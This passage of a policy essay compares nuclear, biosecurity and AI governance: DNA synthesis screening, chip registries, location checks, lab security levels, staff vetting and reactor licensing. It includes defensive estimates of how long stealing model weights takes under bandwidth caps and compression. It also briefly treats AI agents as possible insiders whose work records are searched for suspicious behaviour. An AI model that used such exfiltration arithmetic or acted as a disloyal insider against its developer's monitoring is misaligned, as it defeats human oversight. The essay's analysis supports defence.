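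An inventory also cannot stop somebody from making a pathogen from scratch. In 2002 researchers in New York announced that they had built poliovirus using DNA ordered by mail. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check customers and use software to screen orders for "sequences of concern". ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, defines these as all sequences that contribute to a pathogen's ability to cause disease or to a toxin's effects, whether or not they come from a regulated agent.

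According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 American framework had suppliers examine each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and changes were due on October 13, 2026. The White House replaced the framework on November 5. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. They must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

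The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution.

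Privately funded laboratories and individuals are outside the policy, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to pass a law that covers the whole American market. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes specialists who see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a terrorist could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy leaves older benchtop machines in use, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it. The policy also applies only in the United States, though Hopkins (2026) expects that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to the market (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

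Recent tests of the software are fairly encouraging. AI can redesign a dangerous protein so that its genetic sequence looks less like the original. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a trial of four screening tools on redesigned sequences that the researchers had also cut into fragments. The developers had already updated the tools to handle AI-altered sequences. Two tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and the other two improved after upgrades. This partly answers Esvelt's worry, since a good tool can recognise a fragment without seeing the rest of the order. It does not help with fragments below 50 nucleotides or with suppliers that do not use the tools.

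A test of software also does not show how well companies handle real orders. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say their organisation, the funder Sentinel Bio, hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These targets suggest that the industry does not yet meet them.

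### Chips, registries and location checks

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with uranium. Controlling uranium let states enforce rules and negotiate treaties, and the paper argues that controlling chips offers similar leverage. It recommends that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories, and confirm that owners have scrapped their obsolete chips.

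Chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution, because each chip is a separate object that can carry its own serial number. The supply chain also has few manufacturers. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the main nuclear export list, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

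Regulators can also count the arithmetic operations that chips perform. The total used to train a model is called its training compute, and 10^26 operations has become a common threshold for extra scrutiny. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used this threshold until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California adopted it in a law passed that September. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations; GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

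An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At this rate a developer would need about 29,000 chips running for 100 days to reach 10^26 operations. Few organisations could assemble so many, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. A compute threshold also lets a government act before training starts, whereas the classified threshold in the June 2026 executive order depends on a model's cyber capabilities, which officials can test only once the model exists.

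Belfield proposes a registry that would give every advanced chip a unique number. Owners would then report each sale, and auditors would make random checks. If an owner had secretly disposed of 1% of its chips, auditors who asked to see a random sample of 300 registered chips would find at least one missing about 95% of the time, however many thousands the owner had. Plutonium inspectors have no method this convenient because they must deal with measurement error.

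The auditors have to check that the chips are real. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with diverting AI servers to China through a company in South-East Asia, and alleged that they had used dummy servers to deceive auditors. The IAEA's list of methods for concealing nuclear diversion includes a similar trick, the use of dummy fuel assemblies.

Smuggling happens on a large scale, though nobody has a precise figure. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, partly by relabelling them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, nearly five times the number of H100s in the training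 example above. Smuggled chips go to many buyers and some are less powerful, so they could not necessarily all have been used for one model. A nuclear inspectorate with errors this large would have very little idea who could build a bomb.

Location checks could make chip smuggling harder. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within roughly 1,000 km of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would have required location checks on exported AI chips. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that lets customers locate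 their chips.

Even a perfect registry would not show what the chips are being used for. A company can rent chips over the internet from a data centre in another country while every chip stays where the registry lists it. Uranium enrichment plants raise a similar problem. Lyman warns that a state could divert a small fraction of a large commercial plant's capacity to making weapons-grade uranium, so inspectors need to know how the operator is using the machines.

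For AI, Belfield suggests usage reports from the largest data centres, and describes a proposal by Shavit to send computing puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to solve its puzzle in time may be busy with a training run that its owner has not reported. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is doing. This appeals to companies with trade secrets, but it also means the auditor cannot tell an unreported training run from ordinary work.

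### Why an inventory of weights shows nothing missing

Suppose a company applies the plutonium equation to its newest model. It starts the year with one authorised copy of the weights, receives none, ships none and ends with one. The material unaccounted for is zero, even if a spy copied the file during the year. An inventory can still help the company find forgotten copies on old servers.

To detect a theft, the company has to notice the copying itself, which is easier the longer the copying takes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, would take about 27 minutes. If the company capped traffic leaving those machines at 1 megabit per second, copying would take 185 days, and a thief detected after a week would have less than 4% of the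 file.

A cap like this is practical because text uses little bandwidth. One megabit per second is enough for about 125,000 characters per second, though a busy commercial service would need a higher limit. Thieves can cut the transfer time from 185 days to 46 by compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, which makes the model somewhat worse. A network cap also doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, so it has to be combined with the physical security and staff vetting that nuclear sites use.

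Companies would also have less time to respond than nuclear inspectors do, since someone who steals plutonium still has to make a weapon.

### Are chips AI's uranium?

| | Fissile material | Pathogens | AI chips | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarcity | Few states can produce it | Many occur in nature | Few manufacturers, millions of chips | Costly to train, cheap to store |
| Detectability | Radioactive and measurable, though shielding can hide it | Hard to detect in a closed vial | Large data centres are visible, single chips are not | Looks like any other large file |
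| Copying | Impossible | Grows from a trace | Impossible without an advanced factory | Exact, within minutes |
| Civilian use | Mostly power and research | Medicine and research | Throughout the economy | Throughout the economy |

Chips, like uranium, are scarce and hard to produce, but a bomb uses up its uranium, whereas the same chips can train one model after another. Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and model weights are more like the enriched uranium. Anyone who obtains the weights no longer needs the chips used to train them.

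Better training methods weaken chip controls further. The significant quantity for plutonium has stayed much the same for decades because it depends on physics, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed standard was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about an eighth of that in two years, and would need roughly 3,600 chips instead of the 29,000 in the earlier example.

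Belfield acknowledges that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for chip controls, and expects thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only a few frontier systems. Rising thresholds make sense if the danger always comes from the newest models. But if the worry is a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient, and it would cover more developers every year until a government was regulating ordinary companies and universities. A chip registry would probably give officials several years' warning of who could reach a particular capability, but little information about it after that.

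Distillation is a faster way to get a capable model without a large number of chips. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 model, to train much smaller models, one of which beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Training the original still took many chips, and the smaller models did not match it in everything, but a developer who trains a copy this way needs far fewer chips.

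DNA screening is a better precedent than uranium accounting for preventing distillation, the training of a rival model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's developer, like a DNA seller, can check customers and look for suspicious orders, but both have difficulty when an order is split into parts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Each account might look as harmless as a short DNA fragment. A screening tool can flag a dangerous fragment by comparing it with a known pathogen, but a question sent to train a rival model may be identical to one from a student. AI companies therefore have to look for patterns across accounts, which is harder when a distiller divides the questions among several companies.

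Chip controls are least effective against models whose weights have been published. The 2-terabyte model would fit in the memory of four standard servers with eight H100s each, and a compressed version could fit in one. A registry that can find a 29,000-chip training run would have to track almost every server in the world to find a model running on so few chips.

The number of chips still limits how much AI anyone can run. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend partly on how many AI agents its chips can support, and a state that wants hundreds of thousands of agents cannot run them on a few servers. Chip accounting therefore works best for monitoring governments and large companies, which need enough hardware to be noticed. It is much less useful against a small group that wants one dangerous capability and can download or steal a model that already has it.

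## Securing laboratories and vetting the people inside

A laboratory can base its protections on how dangerous its contents are or on who might attack it. Biologists mostly base theirs on danger and nuclear sites on likely attackers, and AI companies have borrowed from both. None of these places can rely on physical barriers alone, because some of the people best placed to steal something are allowed inside.

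### Matching barriers to germs and guards to attackers

American laboratories follow a government manual that grades biological work from biosafety level 1 to 4. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 2 is for organisms such as salmonella, which make people ill but rarely spread through the air. Staff restrict entry and do anything likely to splash or spray in a ventilated cabinet. Level 3 covers germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis. Fans draw air inwards through two sets of self-closing doors, so that a leak stays inside. At level 4, which covers Ebola and similar viruses, staff usually wear sealed suits with their own air supply and take a chemical shower on the way out.

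The required biosafety level depends on the task as well as the organism. A hospital can test a patient's sample for the virus that causes COVID-19 at level 2, but a laboratory that grows the virus needs level 3. Biosafety barriers do little against theft, since a worker allowed into the laboratory may be able to carry something out. The select agent rules therefore add locks, access records and vetting.

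Nuclear security starts from a "design basis threat", the official description of the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power reactors, tells operators to expect well-trained attackers who are willing to die. They may arrive in several teams, bring a vehicle bomb and have help from an employee. Since 2007 the description has also included cyberattacks. The Commission keeps the number of attackers and their exact weapons secret. The Energy Department writes a separate description for the sites that make and store nuclear weapons materials.

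At least once every three years, regulators test the guards at each nuclear power plant with a mock assault. A trained team attacks with weapons that fire laser beams instead of bullets, and the guards must stop it before it can wreck the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. In the decade before 2001, such exercises exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants, even though the operators knew the dates well in advance. Congress's auditors found in 2003 that plants had often put more guards on duty for the test than on a normal day.

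A 1967 rule excuses reactor owners from defending against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. A federal appeals court upheld the rule after an objector pointed out that reactors planned near Miami were within easy reach of Cuba. The court reasoned that defending the country against other states is the government's job.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, holds the main American store of highly enriched uranium. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached the outer wall of the storage building, which had opened two years earlier and cost about $550 million. They hung banners, threw human blood on the wall and hit it with hammers, but did not get inside.

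The Energy Department's inspector general found that the sensors had detected the activists. But the guards were used to frequent false alarms, many of them from animals, and a camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to reach the activists did not draw a weapon or secure the area.

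Y-12 had a good reputation for security, and its records still supported it. When equipment broke, managers could substitute extra patrols, so the records showed no gap even as repairs piled up. One contractor employed the guards and another maintained the cameras. Federal officials relied heavily on the contractors' self-assessments, under an approach some called "eyes on, hands off".

The site's tests had also been unreliable. In 2003, computer modelling predicted that the guards would lose two of four mock attacks, but they won all four. Investigators found that guards had seen the scenarios in advance. A month after the 2012 break-in, an inspector found a copy of an upcoming security exam, with the answers, in a patrol car.

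The activists wanted people to notice them, but someone copying an AI model would not, so a company with the same lax security habits might not learn for years that its camera was broken.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research institute, adapted the idea of a stated attacker to AI in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that the defences would probably stop:

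| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation, up to about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

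For level 3, RAND's advice includes moving every copy of the weights onto a few tightly controlled systems, cutting the number of people with access, and running a programme to detect disloyal staff. Reaching level 5 requires much more, because the attacker can bribe employees, tamper with hardware before delivery and use software flaws that nobody else knows about.

OpenAI and Anthropic have probably not fully reached level 3. Two people familiar with security reviews placed both companies at or just below it, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact grade, but Anthropic's own description of its security also leaves large gaps.

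*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, explains that the protections cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. RAND's level 3 includes insiders, so their exclusion may be one reason the reviewers marked the company down.

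Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access, and hourly re-authentication for staff with special privileges. The public version of the list redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Some secrecy is normal, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also withholds the details of its design basis threat. But the Commission stages mock attacks on nuclear plants to test their security, and no American regulator tests AI companies this way.

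In a proposal published by the Washington think tank IFP, several of RAND's authors call on the government to have the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' login details. They also want a feasibility study for a level 5 data centre, then small prototypes that run finished models but do not train new ones, and finally full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars. According to IFP, no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state.

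The government would own these sites and private partners would run them, as at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Y-12 had the same arrangement in 2012. This arrangement can work, but the government would have to check the contractors itself and keep its plans for mock attacks from the people it was testing.

Anthropic has begun long-range security research, which it calls "moonshot" projects, but a company should not have to do all of this work alone. Reactor owners are allowed to leave defense against foreign governments to the armed forces, whereas levels 4 and 5 require AI companies to stop foreign intelligence services themselves. If the state wants companies to meet that standard, it has a strong reason to contribute intelligence, testing and probably money.

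### What became of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels, introduced in September 2023, on biosafety levels. Level 1 was for systems that posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and level 2 covered the chatbots of the time. Level 3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon. Each level required stronger protections against theft and misuse, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

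Anthropic first applied the level 3 protections in May 2025, with its Claude Opus 4 model. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the range of attackers they had to stop. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them (Anthropic, 2026).

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and abandoned the system of rising levels, though it still promises to maintain the level 3 protections. For more dangerous capabilities, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that theft or misuse of its models will not lead to catastrophe. At two of the thresholds, help with novel biological or chemical weapons and the automation of AI research, that argument would probably require security close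 to RAND's level 4. Anthropic does not promise to reach level 4 unless its competitors do too.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund give two reasons for the change. Anthropic thought that if it stopped to improve its security while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. The old policy also gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached the next level, because doing so would trigger expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

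Biologists can keep fixed levels because they have advantages that Anthropic lacked. They know most of the organisms in advance, and engineers know how to build a level 4 suite. Anthropic had to set protections for models that did not yet exist, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that RAND's level 5 is not currently possible. A biologist who can't afford a level 3 laboratory must leave tuberculosis cultures to somebody else, but is not in a race that would make this feel like giving up. Funders and safety committees also review a biologist's choice of level, whereas Anthropic assessed itself.

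*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes to fix the self-grading by having federal agencies set the levels. The agencies would have six months to publish a scale, modeled on biosafety levels and the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories, that covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Government levels would bind competitors equally, which answers Anthropic's main complaint, but level 5 would be no easier to build.

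Other companies also mostly write their own rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 11 of 12 published company policies included security for model weights. But the policies are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure companies' written commitments, so a company could be more secure than its score suggests or, as Y-12 was, less secure than its documents suggest.

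### How governments check people

A security clearance is a judgement about a person at one moment. Investigators check the applicant's criminal record, debts, drug use, foreign contacts and honesty, and officials then decide whether to trust the applicant with secrets. The process often takes months. American agencies used to repeat the process every five or ten years, and now add automated checks of records in between.

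The two-person rule guards against the untrustworthy people whom vetting misses. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know enough about the work to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other.

A hypothetical example shows why both controls are useful. Suppose that 5 of an AI company's 5,000 employees would steal the weights if they could, and that a very good vetting process catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. It will catch 4 thieves and miss one. It will also flag about 250 honest employees, so fewer than 2% of those flagged will be thieves. Without any vetting, the chance that a randomly chosen employee is a thief is 1 in 1,000, but the chance that two randomly chosen employees are both thieves is about 1 in 1.25 million. The second figure understates the risk in practice, because conspirators choose each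 other and busy colleagues approve requests without reading them.

The armed forces' Personnel Reliability Program adds continuous observation for people who work with nuclear weapons. Supervisors and doctors report signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking or a mental health crisis, and staff must report their own problems and their colleagues'. A commander can suspend someone immediately without proving misconduct. In the late 1970s the programme covered roughly 120,000 people, and about 4% of them lost their certification each year, often for drug use. Certification has not guaranteed good conduct. In 2014 the Air Force disclosed that dozens of certified nuclear missile officers had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating.

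Scientists who work with select agents go through a narrower check. The FBI compares their names and fingerprints with its databases and bars people in certain legal categories, including those with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs, and most citizens of countries the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. The FBI does not interview applicants or judge their character. Since 2013, laboratories holding the most dangerous agents have also had to assess each person's suitability before granting access and monitor them afterwards.

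### Bruce Ivins and Robert Oppenheimer

Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, had a security clearance and spent two decades working on anthrax vaccines. After the anthrax letters of 2001, he helped the FBI examine the powder. Investigators focused for years on Steven Hatfill, a former Fort Detrick scientist, but never charged him, and the government later settled with him for $5.8 million. They then linked the spores to a flask in Ivins's care and noticed that he had worked alone in the laboratory at unusual hours on nights before the mailings. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone.

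The evidence against Ivins never went before a jury. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link to Ivins's flask but could not prove one. Many other people also had access to spores from that flask. Congress's auditors later criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have dried so many spores without anyone noticing.

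A panel of psychiatrists and other experts read Ivins's medical records with a court's permission and concluded that his history of mental illness should have kept him from getting a clearance. He had hinted at it on Army forms, and nobody had followed up. The panel had hindsight, and it started from the FBI's view that he was guilty.

The FBI's later screening would not have caught Ivins. It began in 2003, and he kept working with anthrax until late 2007, because he had no criminal record and voluntary mental health treatment does not disqualify anyone. Asking about treatment more aggressively could discourage scientists from seeking it. A two-person rule looks more promising, because it would have prevented Ivins from working alone at night, whatever anyone believed about his character. However, it also puts a second person at risk in a dangerous laboratory.

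Even if Ivins was innocent, vetting probably failed somewhere. The letters contained the Ames strain, which few people outside research laboratories could have obtained, so whoever sent them probably had a scientist's access to the strain or help from someone who did.

Officials can use vetting against someone who is not a spy, as they did with J. Robert Oppenheimer. He directed Los Alamos during the war and then advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In 1949 he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. He made enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who became the Commission's chairman in 1953. At the end of that year the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance.

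Oppenheimer had given security officers real cause for concern. He had close friends and relatives who were communists, which the government knew when it hired him, and in 1943 he had lied to counterintelligence officers about an attempt to get information for the Soviet Union. But his security hearing in spring 1954 was badly unfair. The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss. The hearing board studied the FBI's files before it met, while his lawyers, who had no clearance, could not see much of the evidence.

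The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his attitude to the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". The Atomic Energy Commission then ruled against him by four votes to one, citing his character and associations, about a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Removing him protected almost no secrets, but it showed other scientists that they could lose their clearance for giving unwelcome advice. The Energy Secretary cancelled the decision in 2022 because the Commission had broken its own rules.

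The system that let the spy Klaus Fuchs into Los Alamos later rejected a man it considered loyal.

### Vetting the staff of AI companies

AI companies already have insider problems. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in a conference room used by its executives. Some former employees were not surprised, because staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter limits on what employees can access.

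In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. He had copied more than 1,000 files about chips and data centres by pasting their contents into a notes program on his laptop and uploading the notes to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work. Colleagues who took the rules seriously might have helped to stop him, but a background check before hiring probably would not have.

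Labs also give some form of access to far more people than they employ. Anthropic had about 50,000 people at outside firms give feedback on its models, and only those firms had vetted them. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company found out from an outside tip. Anthropic fixed the flaw the same day, and the contractors never gained access to the model weights, but Mythos Preview had been exposed for roughly two weeks.

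AI companies are hiring former intelligence officers to counter state espionage. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. These recruits can recognise an approach by a foreign service, but only the state can check a job applicant's name against its secret files. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, therefore suggest giving AI developers access to official vetting programmes.

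The rules for nuclear power plants are probably a better model than full security clearances. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets what a plant must check before letting someone in unescorted, including criminal history, past employment and a psychological assessment. The employer then decides whether to grant access, supervisors watch for changes in behaviour, and anyone refused can ask for a review. IFP cites the Commission as a precedent for screening AI staff, though it warns that Congress might have to change employment law.

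Unescorted access to a nuclear power plant also does not require American citizenship, while security clearances nearly always do. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, estimated that 38% of the leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. The sample was authors at one major conference, so the proportion inside the frontier companies may differ. Still, a citizenship rule would remove a large part of the workforce. That worry is more than theoretical, because the June 2026 export directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

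Nationality is a poor guide to loyalty. Los Alamos depended on refugees such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. Klaus Fuchs, who spied there for the Soviet Union, was also a refugee, but Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who did the same, were born in New York. Foreign governments can put pressure on employees' relatives who live in their countries, so investigators have reason to ask about family abroad. That risk justifies paying closer attention to some people and limiting what any one employee can copy, but not excluding everyone from a country.

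Biology gives some idea of how much security rules slow research. A 2010 study in *PNAS* by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the American security laws of 2001 and 2002. After the laws, each million dollars of funding produced only a fifth to a half as many papers. The rules can't explain all of that drop, because the government was also spending heavily on new laboratories and researchers, who take time to publish. But even a much smaller slowdown would matter to companies that release new models every few months. IFP notes that a company that pays for strong security falls behind rivals that don't.

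Companies can wrongly flag fewer honest employees by limiting who has access to the weights. Most researchers need to run a model and study its behaviour, which they can do through software that doesn't give them the file. Anthropic planned tools of this kind in 2024, along with temporary permissions and fake weights to lure thieves. If only 200 of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example could reach the real file, the same vetting process would wrongly flag about 10 honest people instead of 250, and the company could investigate each case properly.

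Human vetting also leaves out the AI agents that now do much of the companies' work. Agents have no personal history for investigators to check, and two copies of the same model are poorly suited to a two-person rule because they may share the same fault. Under its policy, Anthropic treats AI systems as possible insiders and plans to search the records of all important development work for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also recommends that once AI can automate AI research, controls should apply to everyone at a company, including the chief executive.

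Stronger security powers make it easier to punish dissent. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). OpenAI may have had good grounds, but outsiders cannot easily tell a real security breach from retaliation. Requiring a government clearance would make retaliation more harmful, because a researcher who lost one could become unemployable at every frontier company. Anyone who loses access should therefore get written reasons, a lawyer who can see the evidence, and an appeal to someone outside both the company and the agency that made the decision. Oppenheimer had the right to a hearing, but the chairman of the agency that decided his appeal had been reading reports of his talks with his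 lawyers.

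## Licences and reviews before dangerous work begins

A company can vet every employee, guard its weights well and still start work that turns out to be too dangerous. American law addresses this risk for reactors and some pathogens by requiring permission before the work begins. No American statute requires a comparable licence to train or release a frontier model, although several bills would introduce one.

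### How a power reactor gets its licence

The applicant has to argue that the plant is safe. Its safety analysis report, which British regulators would call a safety case, describes the site and design, lists possible accidents, and shows by calculation and experiment that the plant would survive them. One standard accident is a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. The applicant must show that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 1,204°C, because hotter metal reacts quickly with steam and turns brittle.

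Most modern applicants also estimate how likely a serious accident is. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation, and each of two emergency pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the reactor loses its cooling this way once in 100 million years. But identical pumps may share a faulty part or a careless maintenance crew. If 5% of a pump's failures also disable the other one, both fail about 6 times in 10,000, and the accident is six times as likely. Engineers add up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for a total below about one damaged core in 10,000 years of reactor operation.

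The Commission's engineers then check the report, repeat some of the calculations and send written questions. The applicant pays roughly $300 an hour for their time but cannot choose the engineers. A separate committee of outside experts gives its own opinion in public. NuScale, which designs small reactors, submitted about 12,000 pages and says it spent more than $500 million preparing them. The technical review took about three and a half years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

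Neighbours and state governments can challenge specific points before a board of three judges, usually a lawyer and two technical experts. The Commission must also hold a hearing before it authorises construction, even if nobody objects. Congress may change this requirement. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) describes six bills that a House committee approved unanimously in September, covering mandatory hearings, staffing, independent technical review and related matters. Finan thinks the reforms will last only if they speed up reviews without weakening safety oversight or public confidence.

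The licence comes with detailed conditions. At many plants, for example, the operator must begin shutting down if an emergency diesel generator is out of service for more than 72 hours. Operators can make small changes without prior approval if the changes raise the chance of an accident no more than minimally. Bigger changes need a licence amendment.

The Commission also stations inspectors at each plant, usually at least two. They work there every day, can go almost anywhere without warning, and move to another site after some years so that they don't get too close to the staff. If they find violations, the Commission can order repairs, fine the operator more than $300,000 a day per violation, or suspend the licence.

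All of this was in place at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, when workers found in March 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's steel lid. A liner less than a centimetre thick was holding back the high-pressure water. The Commission's staff had suspected cracks there and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. The Commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had been reluctant to impose the cost of a shutdown on the company. The owner later paid a fine of $5.45 million, the largest the Commission had ever imposed.

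### Why Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission

The 1954 Atomic Energy Act made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and keeping it safe. By the early 1970s, many people no longer believed it could do both. Its researchers had estimated in the mid-1960s that the worst reactor accident might kill 45,000 people, and the agency withheld that work until 1973. In 1971, a federal court ruled that the agency's environmental reviews broke the law. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted its assumptions about emergency cooling.

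In October 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research, promotion and weapons to what later became the Energy Department. The conflict of interest was a main reason for the split, but the White House also wanted a single agency for energy research after the 1973 oil embargo. Davis-Besse suggests that safety regulators still worried to some extent about the industry's costs after the split.

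AI regulators could face a milder version of the conflict of interest at the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors while paying for their development. The leading bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. Under the June 2026 executive order, the National Security Agency decides which models count as dangerous at hacking, and it has its own uses for such models. Congress could reduce the problem by giving an AI regulator a separate budget and a head whom the president cannot easily dismiss.

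### Reviewing risky pathogen research

A laboratory that wants to keep select agents must apply to one of two federal departments, name an official responsible for compliance, and pass an inspection. Its registration lasts up to three years and covers specific agents in specific rooms. These rules are law, so they bind private companies as well as universities. A few experiments, such as making an agent resistant to the drug that treats it, need separate approval.

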